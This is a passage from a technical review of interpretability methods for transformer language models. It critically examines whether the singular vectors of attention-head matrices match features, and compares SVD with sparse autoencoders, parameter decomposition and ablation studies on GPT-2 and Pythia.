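Franco and colleagues report a 50–90% reduction in components, but on IOI in Pythia it is 38%. They regard many of the components that ACC++ leaves out as spurious, because removing a smaller set is enough to bring the attention weight below the threshold. This doesn't quite follow, because if ten components contribute equally and removing any four is enough, the other six are just as responsible for the attention. ACC++ matches published circuits about as well as the 2025 method does, which is better evidence that the smaller graphs keep the important parts.

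Most ACC++ signals use a single singular direction, whereas the 2025 method's signals more often use several. Chance could also explain much of this. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components (108 heads, 9 MLPs and the embedding). Each can be combined with any of 64 directions, so there are 7,552 candidates. If we picked ten candidates at random, we would expect fewer than one pair to share a component, so nearly every component picked would have a single direction.

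Removing or boosting ACC++ signals also changed IOI performance much more than removing or boosting random signals. As in 2024, this shows that the selected signals matter.

Franco and colleagues had a language model describe tens of thousands of signals, each based on passages where the signal was strong. They counted a description as valid if a judge accepted it significantly more often on those passages than on random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. These shares, like the scores in the previous section, need a comparison with random directions.

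The circuits for single prompts illustrate the paired coordinates well. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends from that token to "Kelly" because both sides of the pair are present. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 receives quite different signals. GPT-2's circuits fall into two clusters according to the order of the names, while Pythia's depend more on the wording of the template.

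### A control for the choice of basis

For the number of terms, neither the 2024 paper nor ACC++ reports a comparison with a random basis or with shuffled coordinates. A random basis is easy to test. Let a₁, …, a₆₄ be a random orthonormal basis of the subspace that the QK matrix reads on the query side. Then

hᵀWg = Σᵢ (aᵢᵀh)(aᵢᵀWg)

is also an exact sum of 64 terms, and we can apply the same selection rule to it. The random basis has to stay fixed across prompts. For any single pair of tokens, we could always choose a₁ along the part of h that the head reads, and one term would then give the whole score.

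If the singular basis needed three terms where random bases typically needed ten, the sparsity would be a property of the singular basis. If random bases also needed about three, the sparsity would come from the selection rule or the hidden states.

A shuffled control would pair each uᵢᵀh with a key coordinate of a different index. Shuffling usually also changes the total score, and the rule keeps fewer terms when the total is small. The comparison would therefore have to use shuffled and unshuffled scores that are equally large relative to the spread of their terms.

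## When singular vectors match features

The strongest claim about the singular basis is that singular vectors are the features a matrix uses. Suppose a matrix responds to features x₁, x₂, … in the hidden state by writing y₁, y₂, …, with strengths s₁, s₂, …:

W = s₁y₁x₁ᵀ + s₂y₂x₂ᵀ + …

This sum is an SVD of W if the x's are orthonormal, the y's are orthonormal and the strengths are positive. If the strengths are also all different, it is the only SVD apart from the signs of the vectors, so computing it recovers the features. The claim therefore requires the features to be orthogonal directions, no more numerous than the rank of W, and used with clearly different strengths.

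### Two features 60 degrees apart

Let W have the rows a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866), which are unit features at an angle of 60 degrees. Each output is the dot product of the hidden state with one feature. The read directions are the normalised sum and difference of the features:

v₁ = (a + b)/√3 = (0.866, 0.5), with σ₁ = √1.5 ≈ 1.22

v₂ = a − b = (0.5, −0.866), with σ₂ = √0.5 ≈ 0.71

Neither singular direction is a feature. If the hidden state equals the feature *a*, its singular coordinates are 0.866 and 0.5, so one feature activates two singular directions.

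We might expect the problem to disappear when the features are nearly orthogonal, but that also depends on their strengths. The table gives the angles between read directions and features, ignoring signs, when we multiply the first row by a strength s:

| Angle between a and b | Strength s of a | Singular values | Angle from v₁ to a | Angle from v₂ to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 1.22 and 0.71 | 30° | 60° |
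| 89° | 1 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 44.5° | 45.5° |
| 60° | 2 | 2.07 and 0.83 | 7° | 37° |
| 89° | 2 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 0.3° | 1.3° |

If a and b have equal strengths, the read directions are their sum and difference unless a and b are orthogonal. Even when a and b are 89 degrees apart, the read directions are almost as far from them as they can be. Doubling the strength of a brings v₁ close to a, but v₂ must still be orthogonal to v₁, so when a and b are 60 degrees apart, v₂ is 37 degrees from b. A good match for the top singular vector is therefore weak evidence that the next one also matches a feature.

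### Training a head to match features

Trained models might still satisfy these conditions, because training can move both the features and the weights. Franco and colleagues test this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* by adding an attention head to the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. Each token's hidden state is a sum of the features present, each multiplied by a random strength between 0 and 1. The model has to reconstruct the strengths from this sum. The head also has to attend to a key token when a chosen feature is present in the query token and its partner is present in the key token. Training minimises

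reconstruction loss + λ × attention loss

so the features and the QK matrix develop together, and we can compare them directly at the end.

Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions form ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added a head that should attend when feature x is in the query and feature y is in the key. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched x, and the right one matched y. x and y had also become orthogonal to all the other features. Elhage and colleagues describe features in superposition as having fractional dimensionality. x and y each have a whole dimension, which leaves eight dimensions for the other 18 features, or 0.44 each.

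A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had to match 20 pairs. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target scores, which fell from 26 for the first pair to 7 for the last.

We can expect this because the score xᵀWy has to be large and the scores of y with other query features have to be small, so Wy should point towards x. By the same argument, Wᵀx should point towards y. If Wy is a multiple of x and Wᵀx is a multiple of y, then WᵀWy is a multiple of y, so y is a right singular vector.

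Alignment appears one pair at a time, starting with the pair with the highest target score. In a run with four pairs, the first left singular vector reached its final position by about step 1,500 of 10,000, while its matching feature hardly moved. The second singular vector shifted until about step 4,000, and then its feature moved abruptly. Franco and colleagues suggest that singular vectors move towards features because this reduces the attention loss, and that features move apart because this reduces the reconstruction loss. Alignment was robust to changes in the number of features (10 to 30 in 10 dimensions), head size, context length, random seed, and λ over two orders of magnitude.

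The runs are less informative about some conditions that matter in language models. Every run with several pairs gives them different target scores. If the scores were equal and the features orthogonal, the QK matrix would have tied singular values, and its SVD would recover only the subspace that the features span. Each feature in the toy model is also present in 52% of tokens by default, and alignment broke down when features occurred in fewer than about 4%. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the pairs in training, so longer training might help. But many features of real text are much rarer than 4%.

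The toy model also has only one head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 64 query-side directions each, for a total of 9,216 directions in a 768-dimensional space, so they cannot all be orthogonal. Heads can share features, and Franco and colleagues point to evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical across heads, but they leave open how a whole model would divide its features among heads.

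### Detecting a feature and representing it

Franco and colleagues also prove theorems about alignment. The most useful one shows that a singular vector may differ from the feature it responds to, even in an ideal case.

Let x₁, …, x_N be the features of query tokens and y₁, …, y_N those of key tokens. The head should give a score of 1 when x₁ and y₁ are present and 0 for every other pair, so we want

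xᵢᵀWyⱼ = 1 if i = j = 1, and 0 otherwise

Let G_x be the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ over all query features, and define G_y in the same way. If every feature occurs independently and equally often, G_x is proportional to the covariance matrix of the query tokens' hidden states. Multiply each of the equations above by xᵢ on the left and yⱼᵀ on the right, then add them up. The result is

G_xWG_y = x₁y₁ᵀ, and so W = (G_x⁻¹x₁)(G_y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

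This matrix has rank one, with its left singular vector proportional to G_x⁻¹x₁ and its right singular vector proportional to G_y⁻¹y₁. By Theorem 1, training leads to these vectors. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, G_x is a multiple of the identity, and the left singular vector is proportional to the feature x₁.

Take the features a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866) again, and suppose the head is looking for a. Then G = aaᵀ + bbᵀ has rows (1.25, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.75), and

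G⁻¹a = (1, −0.577)

The vector (1, −0.577) is orthogonal to b and 30 degrees from a, so the head can use it to measure the strength of a without interference from b. For example, if the hidden state contains a with strength 2 and b with strength 3, it is 2a + 3b = (3.5, 2.6). Its dot product with a is 3.5, because b overlaps with a, but its dot product with (1, −0.577) is 2, the strength of a.

The feature a thus has two directions. The representing direction, a, is what the model adds to the hidden state when the feature is present. The detecting direction, (1, −0.577), is the one whose dot product with the hidden state measures the feature. They coincide only when the other features don't interfere. The distinction matters for interventions. Adding (1, −0.577) to a hidden state doesn't simply add a. Since

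(1, −0.577) = 1.33a − 0.67b

it also lowers b. Someone who treats a read direction as the feature would therefore change two features while intending to change one.

Multiplying the detecting direction by G gives the representing direction, since G(1, −0.577) = (1, 0). We don't know G in a real model, but we can estimate the covariance of the hidden states. If the features vary independently, multiplying the detecting direction by that covariance gives the representing direction a up to scale, even if some features are more common than others. If they vary together, the result is a mixture of the features' representing directions. Like the data-weighted SVD, this calculation uses both the weights and the distribution of hidden states.

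The correction works here because the head detects only one feature. Suppose instead that a matrix M measures both features exactly, with their detecting directions, (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155), as its rows. Its singular values are 1.41 and 0.82, and its read directions are again the normalised difference and sum of a and b. For the hidden state a, M gives the correct output, (1, 0), as the sum of (0.5, −0.5) from the difference direction and (0.5, 0.5) from the sum direction. So M separates the two features perfectly, but neither of its read directions detects or represents either feature.

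### What the theorems assume

The formal version of Theorem 1 proves less than its informal statement suggests. When there are more features than dimensions, usually no matrix can meet all the targets above, because a vector orthogonal to every feature except x₁ would have to be zero. The formula for W then gives the least-squares fit to the targets. Franco and colleagues use this matrix to define the target attention in the theorem, then prove that a head trained to reproduce the attention recovers the matrix. The proof is sound. If two matrices produce the same attention weights, their scores for each query differ only by a constant, and with enough variety in the tokens this forces the matrices to be equal. But the form of the singular vectors is an assumption about the target. For more features than dimensions, the evidence that training on feature pairs leads to alignment comes from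 the toy runs, whose targets depend directly on the features' strengths.

Theorem 2 covers features that are not quite evenly spread. Write G_x = (N/D)(I + E_x), where D is the number of dimensions and E_x measures the departure from an even spread, and do the same for G_y. Let τ = 4‖E_x‖‖E_y‖ + 2‖E_x‖ + 2‖E_y‖, with spectral norms. If both norms are below 1/2 and τ is below 1, the angle θ between the singular vector and the feature satisfies

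sin θ < τ/(1 − τ)

If the two norms are equal, the theorem rules out a right angle only when they are below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the norm for GPT-2 small at 10 to 55, depending on the layer, using dictionaries of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features as a stand-in for the model's own. A value of 10 means that one direction has 11 times the average share of the features' squared length. All of these values are far above 0.11, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2 small.

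Singular vectors can align with features even where the theorem fails, so they also tested uneven features in the toy model. They froze the features, stretched them along one random direction to norms of up to 50, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. But chance alone would give about 0.61, the average cosine between a random direction in ten dimensions and its best match among ten orthonormal vectors. Correcting the singular vectors with G improved the match considerably, as Theorem 1 predicts, which supports the view that singular vectors are closer to detecting directions than to representing ones.

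Theorem 3 fixes a QK matrix that already aligns with one pair of features and lets a second pair move, with a penalty on the overlap between y₁ and y₂. If some arrangement with y₁ and y₂ orthogonal achieves the lowest possible attention loss, training to the optimum must make them orthogonal. This result depends mostly on the penalty. Superposition suggests that in a language model, the pressure to avoid overlap competes with the pressure to store more features.

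### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

We can't compare singular vectors with features in a language model without knowing the features, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If each feature pair matches one pair of singular vectors, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the relative attention (a key's score minus the average score of the others). They measured how unevenly the terms t₁, …, tₙ are distributed with

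S = (average of |tᵢ|)² / (average of tᵢ²)

which is 1 when all the terms have the same size and 1/n when only one is non-zero. Unlike a count of selected terms, S doesn't depend on a rule that discards terms against each other. It still needs a baseline, since 64 products of independent, normally distributed coordinates already give an S of about 0.4.

In the toy model, S fell during training for token pairs that contained relevant features, and was lowest when only one such pair was present. It stayed much higher for tokens without relevant features. This control shows that the head doesn't produce uneven terms for every input.

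For Pythia-160M, they used one prompt from the indirect object identification task and 12 heads that earlier work had linked to that task. The average S fell during training, much as in the toy model, although not every head showed a strong effect. By the end, one to four singular directions were typically enough to reach the total relative attention. Over 128 prompts in GPT-2, counts were also small for most of the heads they examined, but the selection rule behind these counts can produce small numbers by chance.

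The best evidence is a control in which randomly rotating the singular vectors of the Pythia heads, while keeping the singular values, removed the fall in S. Sparse scores therefore do not follow simply from a few large singular values. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, which supports the paper's argument but differs from the toy model, where the most important pair had the largest singular value. A head may have other uses that matter more on other texts.

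This control rotates the singular vectors but keeps the singular values. The result is a different QK matrix with different attention scores, not the same head described in another basis. The control shows that trained heads fit their hidden states better than random heads with the same singular values. We would still need the test described in the previous section to find out whether the singular basis gives sparser terms than another fixed basis for the same head.

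Sparse scores can also arise without alignment. Let a head have the QK matrix W = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, so that it matches a in the query with a in the key, and b with b. Its singular vectors are the normalised sum and difference of a and b, with singular values 1.5 and 0.5:

| Features in both tokens | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, equally strong | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| a only | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

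If the features usually occur together, a single term gives the whole score. Even when only a is present, the first term gives 90% of the score. But the first singular vector is 30 degrees from each feature. Rotating the singular vectors would generally destroy this sparsity too, so the control can't distinguish alignment with a feature from alignment with a common combination of features.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with "cone directions", which many features share. They reply that features derived from singular vectors are often interpretable, but interpretability is weak evidence without a comparison to random directions in the same subspace. A more direct test would take a model with known features, such as the Othello model, and measure the cosines between those features and each head's singular vectors, before and after correcting for the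 covariance.

### More features than singular directions

If a model uses superposition to store more features than it has dimensions, a weight matrix also has too few singular directions to match every feature, since a matrix of rank r has only r with non-zero singular values. In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix has rank 64, while the autoencoder dictionaries mentioned above have 24,576 features per layer.

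For a single head, this objection is weaker than it looks, because a head doesn't have to use every feature in the hidden state. If it responds to only 30, a rank of 64 is enough. We also don't know how many features there are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats the size of a dictionary as a choice made in training and distinguishes it from several ways of counting a model's features. It lists, as one of its questions, whether any test on activations alone could certify that a layer holds more features than dimensions.

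*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares autoencoder features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, with the top 50 SVD axes in each of 18 layers. Only 189 of 82,525 features had a cosine above 0.7 with any axis. This count can mislead because there were only 900 axes, so even a perfect one-to-one match would have covered just 1.1% of the features. The axes also seem to come from the model's activations rather than its weight matrices, so the comparison isn't evidence about the singular vectors of attention heads. It does suggest that a few dozen orthogonal axes per layer miss most of what the autoencoders find.

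Franco and Crovella answer the counting objection by arguing that a head can respond to more than r subspaces if each feature is a sparse combination of singular vectors. With 64 singular vectors, there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, which could accommodate many features.

However, such features overlap. The combinations (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ + v₃)/√2 have a dot product of 1/2, so they are 60 degrees apart, like a and b, and a head that detects the first will partly respond to the second. Sums of features can also be ambiguous. Adding v₁ + v₂ to v₃ + v₄ gives the same hidden state as adding v₁ + v₃ to v₂ + v₄, so the head can't distinguish the two pairs. Features would have to be rare enough for such collisions to be uncommon.

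The reply also means dropping the strong claim that individual singular vectors match features. If features are combinations of singular vectors, a single singular vector is more like a part of a feature than a whole one, and a label for it needn't correspond to anything the model represents. Any vector that the head reads is some combination of its singular vectors, so the reply is informative only if the combinations are sparser than they would be in other bases.

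The toy model handles a shortage of dimensions differently, without forming combinations. When Franco and colleagues gave a head of size 5 up to ten pairs to match, the model put all the least important pairs on the singular direction with the smallest singular value and kept one pair on each of the others. Heads of size 10 with up to 20 pairs did the same. Such a head can confuse the pairs that share a direction, and may even match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another. With ten pairs in a head of size 5, six pairs share a direction, but most of the head's singular vectors still match features. The strong claim can therefore be mostly right about singular vectors even when more than half of the pairs have no direction of their own.

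### Sparse autoencoders

One response to these problems is to stop requiring orthogonality. A sparse autoencoder approximates the hidden state as

h ≈ b₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where the directions dₖ can outnumber the entries of h and can meet at any angle. The strengths aₖ are usually zero and never negative. In the 60-degree example, the dictionary can simply contain both a and b. Because the strengths can't be negative, a direction and its opposite can also stand for unrelated features, which avoids the problem of naming both ends of a singular vector.

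Because of this flexibility, the weights no longer determine the directions. The dictionary depends on the texts, the chosen number of directions and the penalty for using many of them at once. Larger dictionaries often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The dictionary also only approximates the hidden states. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which approximations from an autoencoder with 16 million directions replaced the hidden states at one layer of GPT-4. The resulting model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

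A sparse autoencoder also describes hidden states without describing the matrices that act on them. To learn what a head does with feature dₖ, we still have to multiply dₖ by the head's matrices. Franco and colleagues suggest that ignoring the weights may be one cause of the problems with autoencoders. Franco and Crovella regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Decomposing the weights without orthogonality

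Bushnaq and colleagues, whose report the interpretability company Goodfire published, decompose the weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

W = w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each term, called a subcomponent, has one read vector rₖ and one write vector wₖ, and Δ is a small remainder. This resembles an SVD, but the read vectors need not be orthogonal, nor do the write vectors, and there may be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns.

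Infinitely many such sums exist, so VPD needs a way to choose one. It trains a separate network to estimate, for every token, how necessary each subcomponent is for the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subcomponents with a score of 0 should be removable, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output much. VPD tests this with random removals and with removals optimised to disrupt the output as much as possible. Further penalties favour subcomponents that are necessary on few tokens.

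The matrix M measures a and b exactly, and we can write it as a sum of two terms, one for each row. When only a is present, the second term outputs zero, so we can remove it without any effect. In the singular basis, we need both terms for the same input. A method that rewards removable terms should therefore yield the detecting directions rather than the singular ones.

Dropping orthogonality also removes the earlier problem with decomposing W_Q and W_K separately. When AW_Q replaces W_Q, the singular vectors usually change, but a sum of subcomponents becomes (Aw₁)r₁ᵀ + (Aw₂)r₂ᵀ + …, with the same read vectors. The separation into features no longer depends on the choice of A, though the penalty on the size of Δ still may.

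VPD gives a more complicated description of attention than the SVD does. In the SVD of a QK matrix, each query direction interacts with exactly one key direction. In VPD, every query subcomponent can interact with every key subcomponent, and in models with rotary encoding the interaction also depends on the distance between tokens. The second layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 15 active query subcomponents and 48 active key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs per head at each distance, while the SVD needs at most 128 terms.

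The extra pairs are sometimes informative. One query subcomponent in that layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and another mainly for "there". Together they help detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". An SVD pairs each query direction with only one key direction, so it would have to represent this arrangement with different directions.

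VPD subcomponents can also span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query and a key subcomponent that are necessary on nearly all tokens and interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. An SVD of each head's QK matrix would have split this behaviour into separate pieces.

### How far VPD has been tested

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained active after training. Processing a token required 205 of them on average.

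With d = 768, the 24 matrices have up to 18,432 singular directions with non-zero singular values. Compared with that total, VPD had room for twice as many subcomponents but used only about half as many. Some matrices may still have used more subcomponents than their rank, but the query matrix in the second layer used just 15, and its maximum rank is 768. At least in this small model, the orthogonality of singular vectors may be a greater obstacle to matching features than the number of singular vectors. A larger model may represent many more features, and an imperfect decomposition may miss some.

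How well the decomposition reproduces the model depends on which subcomponents remain. The table gives the loss on new text and the share of the original training compute at which the model itself had reached that loss:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random removal of unnecessary ones | 2.84 | 27% |
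| Only those with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping every term of the SVD would reproduce the original exactly, but wouldn't show which terms a given token needs. VPD identifies the subcomponents each token needs, with some loss of accuracy. The remaining subcomponents are meant to be removable in any combination, but this holds only roughly. After 20 optimisation steps searching for the most damaging removals, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions (a measure of how much they differ) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an optimiser can exploit random interference between unused parts, but they are unsure how much robustness is enough.

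They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLPs. Under each method's usual training, VPD gave better predictions for a given number of active parts. When they matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage, although it did better when the tests differed from its training. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored necessity scores below 0.1.

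VPD's clearest advantage was that it was less prone to feature splitting. The number of subcomponents it used hardly changed when the number available varied from half to four times the standard, whereas larger transcoders used more and more latents. This is because VPD requires that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination. If it split one mechanism into many narrow copies, leaving several of them active at once would make the output too large.

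Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by changing one subcomponent, which responds to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon. They replaced its write vector so that the model would predict the letter "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank change to a matrix, had fewer side effects than this edit when trained on 947 examples. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case, so the result shows that such edits are possible, not that they usually work.

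| | SVD of a weight matrix | Sparse autoencoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decomposes | one matrix | hidden states | all chosen matrices together |
| Directions | orthogonal | any angle | any angle |
| Maximum number of directions | rank of the matrix | chosen in advance | chosen in advance |
| Reconstruction | exact | approximate | exact with Δ, approximate when sparse |
| What selects the directions | the weights and a definition of length | texts and a sparsity penalty | weights, texts and removal tests |
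| Cost | one standard computation per matrix | training a dictionary | training the subcomponents and a network to score them |

The SVD takes by far the least compute of the three and can supply candidate directions for a model of any size. In small models, VPD could help check those candidates. One could compare its read vectors with the singular vectors of the same matrix and count how many singular directions it takes to approximate each read vector. If one is enough for most read vectors, that would support the strong claim. If it takes a few, Franco and Crovella's reply to the counting objection would be closer to the truth.

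## Removing and scaling single singular directions

To find out whether a model uses a singular direction, researchers change that direction's contribution and see whether the model's answer changes. The simplest edit subtracts one term from the matrix. If W′ = W − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, then

W′h = Wh − σᵢcᵢuᵢ

for every hidden state h. The output loses one contribution and keeps all the others. The hidden state itself stays the same, so every other head and MLP that reads it still receives cᵢ.

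We could instead delete the coordinate from the hidden state. In the worked example, W has rows (3, 0, 0) and (4, 5, 0), h is (1, −3, 7) and Wh is (3, −11). Removing the first singular term from W changes the output to (6, −2). Replacing h with h − c₁v₁ = (2, −2, 7) gives the same output, but another matrix that uses only the first entry of h now gets 2 instead of 1. In a transformer, this deletion would also change the divisor in RMSNorm and carry over to later layers. Deleting the coordinate from h therefore tests whether anything downstream uses it, while editing W tests only the effect of this matrix passing it on.

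More generally, we can multiply σᵢ by any factor. A factor of 0 removes the contribution, 2 doubles it, and −1 reverses it. In a QK matrix, the same edit scales one term of every attention score, and softmax then redistributes the attention among all the keys.

### What replaces the coordinate

Removing a contribution amounts to setting its coordinate to zero, but we can also replace cᵢ with some other number r. This changes the output by σᵢ(r − cᵢ)uᵢ. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines several ablations for whole heads and MLPs, and the definitions carry over to a single coordinate:

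| Ablation | Replacement r |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of cᵢ over many texts |
| Resample | the value of cᵢ on another text, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual | the value of cᵢ on a paired prompt with a different answer |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the model the lowest loss |

Zero is an arbitrary choice, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model. Ahmad and colleagues describe an OV direction in GPT-2 small that shows how misleading zero can be. Their prompts have the form "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he" or "she". The top singular direction of head 7 in layer 11 (counting from 0) has a singular value of 22.07, and its top tokens include "herself" and "her". Yet its average coordinate is nearly the same for both answers, at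 0.755 for "he" and 0.774 for "she".

The direction therefore adds a vector of length about 17 to the residual stream on both kinds of prompt. Zero ablation removes the whole vector, which could easily change the pronoun. Mean ablation typically changes its length by only about 0.5. The direction works almost like a bias, but someone who used only zero ablation might conclude that it encodes the person's gender.

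*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zero ablation may also give later components inputs unlike any they normally get, even if the ablated component was irrelevant. With zero ablation, the paper's method had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

The mean isn't always a natural value either. A direction in head 7 of layer 9, with "his" and "he" among its top tokens, has an average coordinate of 0.115 on "he" prompts and −0.453 on "she" prompts, with standard deviations of about 0.03. The overall mean is about −0.17, which is nine or ten standard deviations from both averages. Replacing the coordinate with its value from a prompt of the other kind avoids this problem, though that value may still be unusual in combination with the model's other coordinates.

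The direction's singular value is 8.87, so it contributes about +1.0 on "he" prompts and −4.0 on "she" prompts. It mostly lowers "he" when the answer is "she", which is not clear from its label. Zero ablation would affect the "she" prompts about four times as much as the "he" prompts.

### Learning which directions to keep

GPT-2 small has thousands of singular directions, and testing them one at a time would miss their combined effects. Ahmad and colleagues instead give each direction of every attention and MLP matrix a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1, and train all the masks together while the weights stay fixed. (The matrices include the biases, as described earlier.) Training minimises

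KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence penalises any change in the predictions, and the second term penalises every direction that stays in use.

For OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a low mask receives a coordinate from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different answer. If cᵢ′ is that coordinate, the contribution becomes

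σᵢ(mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ′)uᵢ

so a mask of 0 is a counterfactual ablation. QK matrices are an exception. There the mask simply shrinks a term of the attention score, because mixing in the corrupted prompt would put two incompatible sets of scores through one softmax.

If cᵢ and cᵢ′ are equal, changing mᵢ has no effect on the output, so the penalty pushes mᵢ to zero however much the model depends on the direction. This happened to the direction with singular value 22.07, whose mask is 0.000013. The OV and MLP masks therefore identify directions that distinguish a prompt from its corrupted version, so we can't conclude from them that the model would still work if we deleted the rest.

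They trained separate masks for indirect object identification, gendered pronouns and greater-than (completing a range of years):

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% and 77% | 86% |

A direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01. The percentages exclude directions whose singular values were negligible from the start.

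The pronoun result is good, but the other two are weaker. Masking lowers accuracy on the indirect-object task by nine percentage points, and an exact match of 33% on greater-than is hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning has "minimal impact on performance". Several years can be correct on greater-than, so the masked model may still be choosing later years, but we would need its accuracy to know.

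Ahmad and colleagues also say that their masks give much lower divergence than keeping either the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection of directions, but give no figures for either comparison. Even a large advantage over random selection would be unsurprising, because only the learned masks were fitted to the task.

### What the kept directions do

The highest average masks in the QK matrices belong to the known name movers and related heads, which is some evidence that the method finds relevant heads. In name mover head 9.6, three directions have fairly clear patterns. The top direction gives the first token of a prompt a score 20–25 times larger than later tokens get. The seventh gives names an average score of 3.5 and verbs −4.4. The 28th gives names higher scores, especially at their first mention, and has the highest mask of the three at 0.97.

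Other descriptions are weaker. The twentieth direction of head 10.0 gives the indirect object the higher score in 54–59% of cases. Chance would give 50% if the choice is between the two names in the prompt. Ahmad and colleagues compare this share to the model's success rate on the task, but the model's accuracy is 79% in their table.

Some masks have no obvious explanation. In the greater-than task, many QK directions give a high score to the last two digits of the first year, which the model needs for its answer. The masks treat them very differently:

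| Head and direction | Average score of the year token | How often it scores highest | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1, 26th | 1.86 | 91% | 0.00003 |
| 9.1, 59th | 2.94 | 82% | 1.00 |
| 6.9, 7th | 4.32 | 83% | 0.000007 |
| 6.9, 18th | 4.68 | 83% | 0.15 |
| 6.9, 20th | 4.90 | 67% | 0.99 |

The three directions in head 6.9 look similar, yet their masks range from almost 0 to almost 1, possibly because the directions are redundant. Once one direction supplies enough of the signal, the penalty favours removing the others, and small differences could determine which one is kept. Training the masks again from different starting values would show whether the same directions are kept each time.

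Ahmad and colleagues name directions in only a few attention heads and none in the MLPs. They acknowledge that they have no formal justification for the correspondence between singular directions and causally relevant subroutines, and that their masks can't rotate the directions to fit the task better.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

The most direct causal test replaces the coordinates of the gender directions with their average values on prompts of the other gender. Ahmad and colleagues multiply the resulting change by a scale factor and add it to the residual stream after the last layer. The table gives the logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one, and the share of initially correct answers that switched to the opposite pronoun:

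| Scale | "He" prompts: difference | Switched | "She" prompts: difference | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.53 | | 2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The paper says that these interventions flip the pronoun "with perfect accuracy", but this is true for both groups only when the change is amplified. At a scale of 20, the logit difference is far outside its normal range.

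The asymmetry at a scale of 1 looks like an artefact. Between scales of 1 and 5, the difference falls by about 2.7 per unit of scale in both groups. Extending these lines back to a scale of 0, where there is no edit, gives about 1.6 and 3.75 instead of 2.53 and 2.84, an error of 0.9 in favour of "she" in both groups. An effect of the swap should vanish at a scale of 0, so this offset probably comes from elsewhere, perhaps from a bias that only one of the two calculations includes. Without the offset, a swap at a scale of 1 would leave both differences close to zero.

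The slope is more informative than the switching rates. The logit of "he" minus that of "she" differs by 2.53 + 2.84 = 5.37 between an average "he" prompt and an average "she" prompt. Swapping the gender directions changes it by about 2.7, so the direct contributions of this handful of directions account for roughly half of the difference.

As with the "fire" direction, the sign of the effect is close to guaranteed, and here no later layer can alter the effect because the edit comes after the last one. The experiment's new finding is that the coordinates differ between the two contexts by enough to matter.

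### Detectors and effectors in MLPs

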